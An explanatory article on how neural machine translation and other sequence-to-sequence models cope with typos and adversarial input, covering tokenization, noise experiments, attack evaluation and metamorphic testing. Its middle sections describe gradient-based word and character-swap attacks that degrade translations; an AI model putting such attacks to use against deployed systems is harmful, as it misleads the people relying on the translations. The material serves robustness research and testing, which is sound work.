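# Robustness of machine translation and other sequence-to-sequence models to noisy and adversarial input

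## What do translation models do with a sentence, and what would robustness mean?

In machine translation, a computer program converts text from one human language into another. Since the mid-2010s, most of these programs have been neural networks, and most of those are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one text (the source) and generate another (the output). Models with the same design can also summarise an article or answer a question about it.

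People often mistype, abbreviate or spell by ear in the text they give these systems, and a few alter text on purpose to make a program go wrong. A perturbation is any such change to the source before the model reads it, and a model is robust to the extent that its output stays good despite these changes. A human reader barely pauses at "doctro" for "doctor", but a neural model may receive an input that has almost nothing in common with the correct one because of how it takes in text.

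### Encoder and decoder

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built one of the first complete neural translation systems. The system used two recurrent networks, which process text one position at a time. The encoder turned the source sentence into 8,000 numbers, however long the sentence was, and the decoder generated the translation from those numbers.

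Early systems with this bottleneck often translated long sentences badly. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the remedy, called attention. The encoder keeps a separate vector for each position in the source, and at every step the decoder takes a weighted average of these vectors, with the largest weights on the positions most useful for the next word. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), uses attention throughout instead of recurrence. Every position in its encoder can draw on every other, so a misspelled word can alter the vectors of its correctly spelled neighbours as well as its own.

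The decoder works token by token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source x and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole output y of n tokens is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network so that this formula assigns high probability to the human translations in the training data. Each output ends with a special end-of-sentence token, which lets the model assign probabilities to outputs of any length.

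Generation of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each chosen token becomes part of the input for choosing the next. A wrong token therefore affects all the tokens that follow. The output has no fixed length and ends when the model produces the end symbol or reaches a limit the operator has set. The decoder is in effect a language model conditioned on the source, so it can keep writing fluent sentences even when the encoder's vectors carry little usable information.

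### Choosing the output

The formula scores outputs but does not find the best one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token outputs, far too many to score. The simplest shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares it with exhaustive search, which is impractical, and beam search, the standard compromise between the two.

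Beam search keeps a small number B of partial translations. It extends each with every token in the vocabulary, keeps only the B most probable results, and repeats, setting a translation aside as finished when the end symbol appears. Suppose the decoder gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "A" 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more probable output, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit of beam search with a beam of two.

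Widening the beam beyond a certain point often makes translations worse, according to *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021). In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable translation under an English-to-German Transformer, and for more than half of the sentences it was empty. They trace this to a bias towards short outputs, which ordinary beam search hides because it considers few candidates. The translation a user receives therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model's probabilities. A system can also sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same source may yield different translations on different runs.

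### What a typo does to the tokens

Early neural translation systems took whole words as tokens and had limited vocabularies. Sutskever and colleagues kept the 160,000 most frequent source words and the 80,000 most frequent target words, and replaced every other word with the single symbol UNK, for "unknown". One of their sample translations refers to Ulrich Hackenberg, a board member of the carmaker Audi, as "Ulrich UNK". Under this scheme most misspelled words become UNK, so the model cannot distinguish them.

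Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, offered a solution that soon became standard. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In their toy example, the program learns merges from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and can then write the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er". The WordPiece and Unigram algorithms choose the pieces by different criteria but also keep common words whole.

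For misspellings this has an awkward consequence. The tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, matches strings of letters and makes no allowance for near misses. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, a comparison of tokenizers from well-known language models, show what happens when someone types "doctro":

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
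| GPT-2 | 50,257 | doctor | doct + ro |
| mBERT | 110,000 | doctor | doc + tro |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | doctor | doct + ro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

In the first four rows, the correct and misspelled words share no tokens. Longer words can split in stranger places. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "development" is one token, but a stray "f" splits it into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", so one of the model's input tokens is the unrelated word "elf".

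*Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Park, Sung and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of typos changing a translation. The French phrase "De petites fenêtres, une taille déshumanisante" means "Small windows, dehumanizing scale". When the nouns were misspelled as "fenêpres" and "taile", the first was split into five pieces and the second into "tail" and "e". An ordinary French–English model then produced "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve." This output is grammatical, and a reader who knows no French couldn't tell from it that the original mentioned windows.

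Using characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text, one per unaccented Latin letter) avoids the break-up. In the ByT5 row, the two words contain the same six tokens, with the last two exchanged. However, the sequences are longer. In *ByT5*, which describes a model that reads bytes directly, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) report an average of 4.1 bytes for each subword token of the sister model mT5. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the length, so it increases roughly seventeenfold for the same text. This is a large part of why subwords have remained the usual choice.

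A changed token sequence does not necessarily cause a wrong translation. The rest of the sentence may make the intended word clear, or the same misspelling may have appeared in the training data.

### The models

The recurrent systems of the mid-2010s typically learned one language pair from a collection of sentences and their translations. The first Transformers did the same, and single-pair Transformers are still used. Those in the public OPUS-MT collection that Peters and Martins examine in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) have between 74 and 235 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Multilingual models use one network for many languages, so that languages with little data benefit from the others. Meta's M2M-100 and NLLB-200 appear often in the research. NLLB-200 covers about 200 languages and comes in sizes from 600 million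 to 54 billion parameters.

Another approach is pretraining, in which a model first learns from plain text without translations and its developers then adapt it to a task. Google's T5 and its multilingual version mT5 treat every task as turning one text into another. During pretraining, they learn to fill in short stretches that a program has blanked out of a passage. BART, from Facebook, learned to restore passages in which a program had blanked out stretches and shuffled the sentences. Learning to repair such passages may not prepare a model for typing errors, because missing words are a different kind of damage from misspelled ones.

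Large language models such as GPT-3.5 mostly have no separate encoder. A user writes an instruction, called a prompt, followed by the source sentence, and the model continues the text. The formula for generation still holds, with x now standing for the instruction and the source together. Some models receive extra training for translation, such as TowerInstruct, a seven-billion-parameter model for ten languages. The size, training data, tokenizer and often the architecture all changed from one generation of models to the next, so when a newer model handles noise better, it is hard to say which change is responsible.

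### Scoring a translation

Most experiments automatically score outputs against a human translation, called the reference. One such score, BLEU, measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in the reference. It gives no extra credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does, and it penalises outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. A correct translation can score poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

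The chrF score compares runs of characters instead. It combines the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending gets partial credit.

COMET is a neural network trained on human judgements of quality. It takes the source, the output and the reference and returns a score, which lets it recognise a good paraphrase. In experiments with noise, researchers must choose whether to give COMET the clean source or the misspelled one that the translation model received. Peters and Martins give it the clean one. A five-point drop in BLEU does not represent the same loss of quality as a five-point drop in COMET.

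### Three meanings of robustness

We define the loss from a perturbation as the score of the clean sentence's translation minus the score of the changed sentence's translation, both measured against the same reference. This measure is fair only if the change preserved the sentence's meaning. Researchers have used "robust" for three different quantities based on this idea, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

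**Average loss under random noise** is measured by having a program swap, drop, double or mistype characters in a chosen share of the words, then averaging the loss over many sentences. This synthetic noise is easy to control and repeat, and each noisy sentence can be compared with its clean original. Its weakness is that it doesn't resemble human errors, which cluster around common misspellings. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it. Random swaps produce many strings that hardly anyone has written, so training doesn't prepare the tokenizer for them in this way.

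**Loss on text that people write.** Natural noise is the errors and informal spellings that people produce themselves, and it is what most users of a translation service would care about. Its effect is harder to measure because social media posts seldom come with a corrected copy, so there is often no score on clean text to compare with. Such posts also differ from news or official prose in subject and style, so a low score may reflect slang or unfamiliar topics more than spelling.

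**Worst-case loss under chosen edits** is the largest loss that any edit within agreed limits can cause, where the limit might be replacing a single letter. A sentence of 100 letters in a 26-letter alphabet allows 2,500 such replacements. If exactly one of them ruins the translation, a test with random replacements will almost always miss it and make the model look robust, although an attacker needs only that one. An adversarial example is an input with a perturbation chosen to make a particular model fail.

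*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use its gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would raise the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Neither attacker can usually try every combination of edits, since two replacements in the same sentence already allow about three million. The damage found by a practical search is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a failed attack does not prove that no ruinous edit exists.

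## How much damage did spelling errors do to early neural translation?

In 2016, researchers had some reason to hope that translation systems that read text letter by letter would cope with misspellings. The idea was plausible because "doctro" still contains all the letters of "doctor". Zhao and Zhang (2016), in *An Efficient Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that their model could translate a misspelled word "like human beings". Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016), in *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, showed their system, char2char, correctly translating a misspelled German sentence.

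Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of misspellings on whole collections of sentences instead of handpicked examples. Every system they tried translated much worse, including those that process text as individual characters.

### Three systems and five kinds of noise

Belinkov and Bisk took transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, each with an English translation, and added spelling errors to the source text. The test sets had about 800 to 1,400 sentences each.

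Belinkov and Bisk compared three recurrent systems, all trained on clean text. Nematus, a toolkit behind several leading entries in translation competitions, takes subword tokens as input. Lee and colleagues' char2char takes in and outputs single characters. CharCNN builds a vector for each source word from its letters and outputs whole words. Belinkov and Bisk used existing Nematus and char2char models for German and Czech, and trained charCNN themselves on TED talks in all three languages. Because charCNN was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, its scores are hard to compare directly with those of the other two.

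| Noise | What the program does to a word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters, but never the first or last | noise → nosie |
| Middle random | Shuffles all the letters except the first and last | noise → nisoe |
| Fully random | Shuffles all the letters | noise → iones |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces one letter with a neighbouring key | noise → noide |
| Natural | Substitutes a misspelling that somebody once wrote | Trotzdem → Trozdem |

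The first two leave words of fewer than four letters alone.

For the natural noise, they had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they compiled lists of individual errors that people had made. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. A program then replaced every word in the TED talks that appeared in the list with one of its recorded misspellings, chosen at random.

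### The losses

These are the BLEU scores for German into English:

| System | Clean | Swap | Middle random | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (subwords) | 34.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| char2char (characters) | 30.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| charCNN (words built from characters) | 34.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

The results were similar in the other languages. In French, where they tested only charCNN, the score fell from 42.5 to 10.5 under swaps and 17.4 under natural errors. In Czech, the three systems scored between 25.7 and 29.7 on clean text, but only between 10.2 and 11.9 on text with natural errors. Nematus, the only system that doesn't work from characters, scored slightly higher than the other two on the Czech text with natural errors.

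Changing one letter of a word to imitate a keyboard typo hurt Nematus more than shuffling the whole middle of the word. Belinkov and Bisk attribute this to the new letter, which breaks patterns the model has learned. Word length probably matters too, because the keyboard program altered every word, including short grammatical ones like "der" and "ist", which the swaps and middle shuffles left unchanged.

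### The Cambridge sentence

A well-known internet joke claims, in scrambled spelling, that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version to the three systems, to Google Translate (in February 2018) and to a native German speaker who didn't know the joke. Here is the start of the German, with part of each translation:

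| | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| Source | Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstiät speilt es kenie Rlloe in welcehr Reiehnfogle … |
| Human | According to a study from Cambridge university, it doesn't matter which order letters … |
| Nematus | Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrant Unievrstilt splashed it kenie Rlloe in welcehr Reiehnfogle … |
| char2char | Cambridge Universtätte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtätten … |
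| charCNN | … it's a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling … |
| Google Translate | … it is clear to kenie Rlloe in which Reiehnfogle is advancing the boulders … |

Nematus copied most of the words it couldn't translate, so its translation was obviously wrong. The two character-based systems produced mostly English words in mostly English grammar, but kept almost nothing of the original except the name of the university. Both kinds of output score low on BLEU, but the second is more likely to mislead a reader.

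The experiment directly compares machine translation with a human translation on only one sentence, which became a joke because people find it easy to read. Nobody measured how well a human translator would have done on the scrambled TED talks, including the fully random version.

### Would a spell checker have fixed it?

An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before translating. Belinkov and Bisk translated the texts with natural errors using Google Translate, then corrected them with Google's spell checker, always accepting its first suggestion, and translated them again.

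| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The checker recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, but it made the Czech results slightly worse. It often gave a long list of possible Czech word forms, and the first was frequently wrong for the sentence. A person choosing from the list would presumably have done better.

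The kinds of errors explain part of the difficulty. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German ones by hand. Around 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", where the missing "t" makes no audible difference, or "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees). Another 32% had a letter missing, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest were mostly wrong verb forms, swapped or inserted letters and variant spellings. "Zieht" is a correctly spelled German word, so a checker that looks at words one at a time would not flag it. The French list contained many errors of this kind because writers often confused words that sound alike.

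The percentages are rough because they come from only 40 examples, and many of the writers were still learning German. Even so, the two largest groups, dropped letters and misspellings based on pronunciation, are errors that none of the four synthetic noises was designed to imitate. Those programs only reorder letters or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

### How severe was the test?

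The headline figures come from text with far more errors than most people would send. Swaps altered every word of four letters or more, or 51% of the German tokens, and full shuffling altered 77%. The natural errors replaced every word that had an entry in the list, or about 40% of the tokens in French and German and 51% in Czech. The German list had only 1,344 words, but many were short and common. It covered about a quarter of the words longer than four letters.

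Belinkov and Bisk also measured what happened when they altered only some of the words, and these results are more informative about ordinary use:

| German tokens with a swap | Nematus | char2char |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 30.0 |
| 5% | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| 10% | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| 15% | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| 21% | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| 51% | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Nematus lost more than four BLEU points, a large drop, when one word in twenty was misspelled. It lost three points when 3.7% of the tokens contained natural errors. Its score fell gradually as errors became more frequent, with no threshold below which they were harmless.

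The same data show that much of the gap between swaps and natural errors comes from how many words each changed. With 38% of tokens changed, Nematus scored 10.7 on natural errors and would have scored roughly 8.5 on swaps, interpolating from the points on either side. Those scores are much closer than the 10.7 and 3.4 in the main results.

Some of the fall also comes from how BLEU is calculated. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. Suppose a system loses every misspelled word and translates all the others as before. If a share p of the words is misspelled, the match rate for single words is multiplied by 1 − p, the rate for pairs by (1 − p)², and so on up to (1 − p)⁴ for runs of four. The score is therefore multiplied by (1 − p)^2.5. For Nematus with 5.2% of tokens swapped, this predicts a score of 29.9, the same as the measured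 score. For natural errors in 37.8% of tokens, it predicts 10.4, and the measured score was 10.7.

This model is crude because it assumes one output word per source word and evenly spread errors, but it fits well enough to suggest that Nematus mostly failed one word at a time. A score of 10.7 doesn't necessarily mean that Nematus also mistranslated the correctly spelled words. Under the heaviest swapping, the predicted score is 5.7 and the measured score was 3.4, so at that level the damage had probably spread to the correctly spelled words.

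The experiment shows that these systems had little of a human reader's tolerance for misspelling, and that even a few errors measurably reduced translation quality. It doesn't measure how much quality a typical user lost, which depends on how often people misspell words, which words they misspell, and whether their errors look like the ones in the lists. An average over a test set also doesn't show whether most translations got slightly worse or a few became useless.

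### A milder test with a fairer comparison

A few months earlier, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, had run a smaller experiment with lighter noise. They trained two German-to-English systems on the same data. One read subwords and the other read characters, and both wrote subwords, so the comparison isolates the effect of the input units better than Belinkov and Bisk's does. At each position in a word, a program swapped two letters, or replaced one with a random character, with a probability of 5%. For a six-letter word, that means roughly a one-in-four chance of damage. A further test scrambled every word apart from its first and last letters. The BLEU scores on news articles were:

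| Noise | Subword input | Character input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| 5% swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| 5% replacements | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Every word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Under light noise, reading characters instead of subwords cut the loss from swaps by about half and the loss from replacements by around 40%. It hardly helped under full scrambling. On a test set that mixed clean sentences with all three kinds of noise, the subword system scored slightly higher, 21.9 to 21.1, even though it had done worse on each kind of noise separately.

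The subword system's losses are similar to those of Nematus at comparable error rates, which is some evidence that neither study's result was specific to one model. But both studies used artificial errors or artificial placement, so Heigold and colleagues advise taking their results "with a grain of salt".

Heigold and colleagues also tried Google Translate, in February 2017, on an English sentence about paying for a meal by card. The German translation was perfect when the sentence was spelled correctly. Swapping a few letters turned "menu" into "mneu", which the system translated as "Mneu", and "on" into "no", which it translated as "nicht" (not). A human reader would have guessed "on" from the context. Another swap changed a price of $10.74 to $1.074, which they concede would probably have misled a human reader too.

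### Why reading characters was not enough

A character-level model's input contains the information needed to recognise a misspelled word, but whether the model does so depends on the features it has learned to detect.

Both char2char and charCNN detect runs of letters by sliding a large set of filters along the text. Each filter responds strongly to certain runs, up to eight characters long in char2char and six in charCNN, and only the strongest responses reach the later layers. A filter weights each position in the run separately, so one that responds strongly to "univer" may barely respond to "unievr". The German word "Universität" contains six runs of six letters, and swapping the "v" and the "e" changes all of them except "rsität". The word still looks almost the same to a person, but most of the patterns that charCNN would use to identify it are gone.

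Clean training text gives a model no reason to ignore letter order. The letters are always in the right order there, and that order helps to tell similar words apart, so a filter that ignored it would usually make the translation worse. There are also too many scrambled forms for a model to simply memorise. Heigold and colleagues note that a word of n letters has up to (n − 2)! versions with its first and last letters in place, which makes 720 for an eight-letter word. They argue that large enough networks can represent this variety, and that the problem is how people train them. Belinkov and Bisk's results support this, because charCNN translated scrambled words well after training on scrambled text.

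Character models have a weakness of their own. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, found that unfamiliar characters, such as emoji, could spoil char2char's translation of the rest of the sentence. To isolate the effect, they trained char2char to copy a million random strings of 5 to 15 characters. It scored 92.9 BLEU on new strings made of the same 164 characters, but 54.5 on strings drawn from a wider set of 705. When they let the system mark characters it didn't know as unknown, and filled these in correctly afterwards, the second score rose to 96.6. The system could copy familiar characters well when it didn't have to process unfamiliar ones.

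## When is a changed translation the model's fault?

The experiments on spelling errors scored every translation against the reference for the clean sentence, which is fair only if the damaged sentence still means the same thing. Random letter swaps usually preserve meaning, although Heigold and colleagues' swap that turned $10.74 into $1.074 did not. An attacker who can replace whole words can easily change the meaning. If a program changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a correct translation will have the opposite meaning, so its score against the old reference will fall. The test will then count the attack as successful even though the model made no mistake.

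That example comes from Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They argue that an attack on a translation system should count only if it preserves the source's meaning and destroys the output's. They also propose a way to measure both.

### Scoring the source as well as the output

Let x be the original source and x′ the changed one. Let y and y′ be the model's translations of x and x′, and let r be the reference. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of texts a and b, from 0 to 1. This score can come from human raters or from an automatic metric such as chrF divided by 100.

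The first quantity is the source similarity, s(x, x′). The second is the relative decrease in the target score:

d = [s(y, r) − s(y′, r)] / s(y, r)

If y′ scores at least as well as y, d is 0. Dividing by the clean score makes language pairs easier to compare, because a system that starts with a high score has more to lose. The success of the attack is the sum of the two:

S = s(x, x′) + d

S is greater than 1 exactly when d is greater than 1 − s(x, x′), that is, when the output's score fell by a larger fraction than the source's similarity did.

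In one of Michel and colleagues' two worked examples, the French source was "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès". The attack changed three words to the misspellings "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". The model's translation of the original, "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", was already a poor match for the reference, "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits". Its translation of the misspelled version was "de plus." The source similarity was 0.8089 and the target score fell by 84.06%, so S was 1.65.

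The other example is "C'était en Juillet 1969", which the attack changed to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The source similarity was 0.5446 and d was 0, giving an S of 0.54, so the attack counted as a failure. However, the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. The new translation scored no worse, apparently because the reference begins with "This is". The source similarity is also misleadingly low. The two misspelled words make up half of a four-word sentence, but a French reader would have little trouble with either. The formula is sensible, but its result depends heavily on the similarity score.

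### Three attacks compared

Michel and colleagues used the framework to compare three attacks that replace up to three words, using the model's gradients to choose them. The unconstrained attack can replace a word with any other in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack can use only the ten words whose vectors inside the model are closest to the original word's. The character-swap attack swaps neighbouring letters inside a word until the result is not in the vocabulary, or repeats the last letter if that fails.

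In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building), and the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" (interrogate). Both replacements remove the "why" from the sentence, so a good translation should change. The character-swap attack produced "Puorquoi", which is still recognisable as "Pourquoi".

These are the results for a French-to-English Transformer that reads whole words:

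| Attack | Source similarity | Decrease in target score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Character swap | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

Only character swaps pass the threshold when damage to the source is counted as well as damage to the output. The unconstrained attack would look the strongest if only damage to the output counted. Results were similar for the other systems. Across twelve combinations of architecture, vocabulary and language pair, character swaps scored between 1.03 and 1.10. The unconstrained attack exceeded 1 once, at 1.005, and the nearest-neighbour attack never did.

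Word-based models are easy to attack with character swaps because every misspelling becomes the same unknown symbol. When the Transformer used subwords, character swaps caused a smaller decrease of 0.179, but the attack still passed the threshold.

### Did human raters agree?

Because chrF counts shared runs of characters, it might give attacks high scores just for keeping most of the letters. Michel and colleagues therefore asked people to rate how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means that the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless, 1 that only the topic is the same, 2 that some key information differs, and 3 that only details differ. Pairs with essentially equal meaning score 4 if they contain unnatural expressions and 5 if both sentences are well formed.

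French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and changed sources, 300 for each attack. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs, each made up of a reference and a translation. In 900 of these the translation came from an attacked source, and in 300 from a clean one. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The correlations between the ratings and three automatic scores were:

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
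|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

METEOR matches words between two sentences and gives credit for shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases. The advantage of chrF over METEOR was statistically significant in French but not in English.

Michel and colleagues concede that chrF may give character swaps an advantage. Nearest-neighbour replacements preserved the source better than character swaps in Czech and German when measured by METEOR, though not in French. They reply that chrF correlated better with the raters' judgements even on the nearest-neighbour pairs (0.606, against 0.584 for METEOR).

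This supports chrF as the best of the three scores, but its correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was lowest, at 0.383, for character swaps, the attack that chrF ranks highest, although this may be partly because raters gave most of those pairs similar marks. chrF also cannot recognize when a small edit changes the meaning. Changing one letter turns "Il est mort" (he is dead) into "Il est fort" (he is strong), and chrF scores this like any other one-letter typo. Average results for harmless misspellings are therefore more trustworthy than the score for any single attack.

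### Robustness and consistency

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, avoided measuring source similarity. They used light noise, such as misspelling each word with a probability of 10%, and assumed that it left the meaning intact. Their first measure, which they call robustness, is a ratio of quality scores over a test set:

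ROBUST = Q(y′, r) / Q(y, r)

Q is any score of translation quality, and they use BLEU. This is the same as 1 − d, except that d can't be negative.

They illustrate it with two imaginary models. One falls from 40 BLEU to 38 under noise, a robustness of 0.95, and the other stays at 37, a robustness of 1. The second is less sensitive to noise, but the first still translates noisy text better, so it is the better choice for a user with misspelled text. The ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method reduced sensitivity or just improved translation in general. A bad system can also get a high ratio, since one that scores 5 BLEU with or without noise has a robustness of 1.

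The second measure, consistency, needs no reference translation. It compares the model's two outputs with each other:

CONSIS = 2ab / (a + b), where a = BLEU(y′, y) and b = BLEU(y, y′)

The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two BLEU scores, which differ because BLEU is not symmetric. In one example, a model correctly translated the Finnish "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" as "It certainly seems very likely". When "tuntuu" (seems) was misspelled as "tumtuu", the output became "It will probably darken quite probably." The misspelling is also one letter away from "tummuu" (darkens), so only the rest of the sentence shows which word the writer meant. The two outputs share few words, so the consistency score is low, and calculating it doesn't require a reference translation.

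High consistency implies robustness, but low consistency doesn't prove that quality fell, because a sentence can have several good translations. When Niu and colleagues varied the amount of noise, they found correlations between robustness and consistency of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. With 10% of words misspelled, an English-to-German model fell from 39.7 BLEU to 29.4, which is a robustness of 0.74, and its consistency was 0.61.

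Comparisons of consistency between language pairs are less reliable. Their English-to-French and English-to-Japanese models had almost the same robustness to misspellings, about 0.82, but consistency was 0.72 for French and 0.55 for Japanese. A consistency of 0.6 might therefore be poor for French but fairly good for Japanese.

Later researchers changed the definitions. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) treats consistency as a separate goal, because another program may take the translation as input and need it to be stable. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) keeps Niu and colleagues' definition of consistency but defines robustness as a difference in BLEURT scores instead of a ratio of BLEU scores. BLEURT scores come from a neural network trained on human ratings. Robustness scores from different papers can therefore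 be on different scales.

### Tests with a known relation between input and output

Software engineers use a related technique, metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester makes a known change to the input and checks whether the output changes as expected. For translation, the tester can use ordinary, correctly spelled sentences, and even edits that deliberately change the meaning.

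He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, replaced one noun or adjective with another that fitted the sentence, and expected the grammatical structure of the translation to stay the same. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the version with "cute people", but its translation of the version with "tall people" meant "I live on campus, I am tall." Their program detects such cases by using a parser to label the grammatical relations between the words of each translation. It then counts the relations of each type, adds up the differences between the two translations' counts, and reports the pair if the total exceeds a threshold.

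The test started with 200 sentences from CNN articles. In its most accurate version, 69.5% of the reports for Google Translate and 70% of those for Bing contained a real translation error. A report counted as correct even if the error was in the translation of the original sentence, so these figures don't show how often the one-word change caused the error.

In *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replaced a word in a sentence and expected only that word's translation to change. Their program chose replacements with word vectors very similar to the original word's and discarded any that altered the grammar. Google Translate translated "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese meaning "very good research", but when "Women" replaced "Men", the Chinese meant "a lot of research".

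The researchers checked 400 of these test sentences by hand and found 397 suitable. They then inspected 298 pairs of translations. Google Translate was inconsistent in 36% of them, and a Transformer the researchers had trained was inconsistent in 47%. Differences in tone or in the spelling of a name also counted as inconsistencies, so these percentages are not error rates. The automatic check could wrongly flag two Chinese phrases that both mean "not yet", and it could miss a single added character meaning "but".

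Other tests use different relations. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) compares translations of the same phrase, such as a noun phrase, in different contexts. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) describes a test that inserts an optional phrase into the source sentence and checks that the rest of the translation keeps its structure.

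All these tests penalise change, so a model that completely ignored the edited word would do well on them. Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, tested for the opposite fault by changing or removing a word so that the meaning changed, then reporting any translation that stayed exactly the same. When "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" became "The South has died as a hub", the Chinese translation still meant that the South had become one. From 200 sentences, the method produced 452 reports with an average precision of 56.6%. A stricter filter left 28 reports, all correct.

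The "died" example shows a conflict between the two goals. A model handles typos by treating an unlikely word as a mistake for a likely one, and "died as a hub" is an unlikely phrase. The same process that corrects "doctro" can also remove something unusual that the writer meant. A high consistency score is therefore a good sign only when the edit should not have changed the translation.

### Do perturbed texts mislead the metrics?

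Many recent experiments use COMET or other neural networks to score translations. These networks take text as input, so noise may affect them too. The source, the translation and the reference can each cause a different problem.

Whether a metric receives the clean or the noisy source makes a difference only if it relies on the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested how much the source matters by replacing it with an unrelated sentence, while keeping a good translation and its reference. In a separate test they replaced only the reference. These are the average scores over 6,902 examples:

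| Metric | Original | Source replaced | Reference replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

Since an entirely wrong source lowered COMET scores by only 0.04 on average, a few typos in the source probably matter little. Two newer metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, depend on the source much more, so the choice between a clean and a noisy source could affect their scores more.

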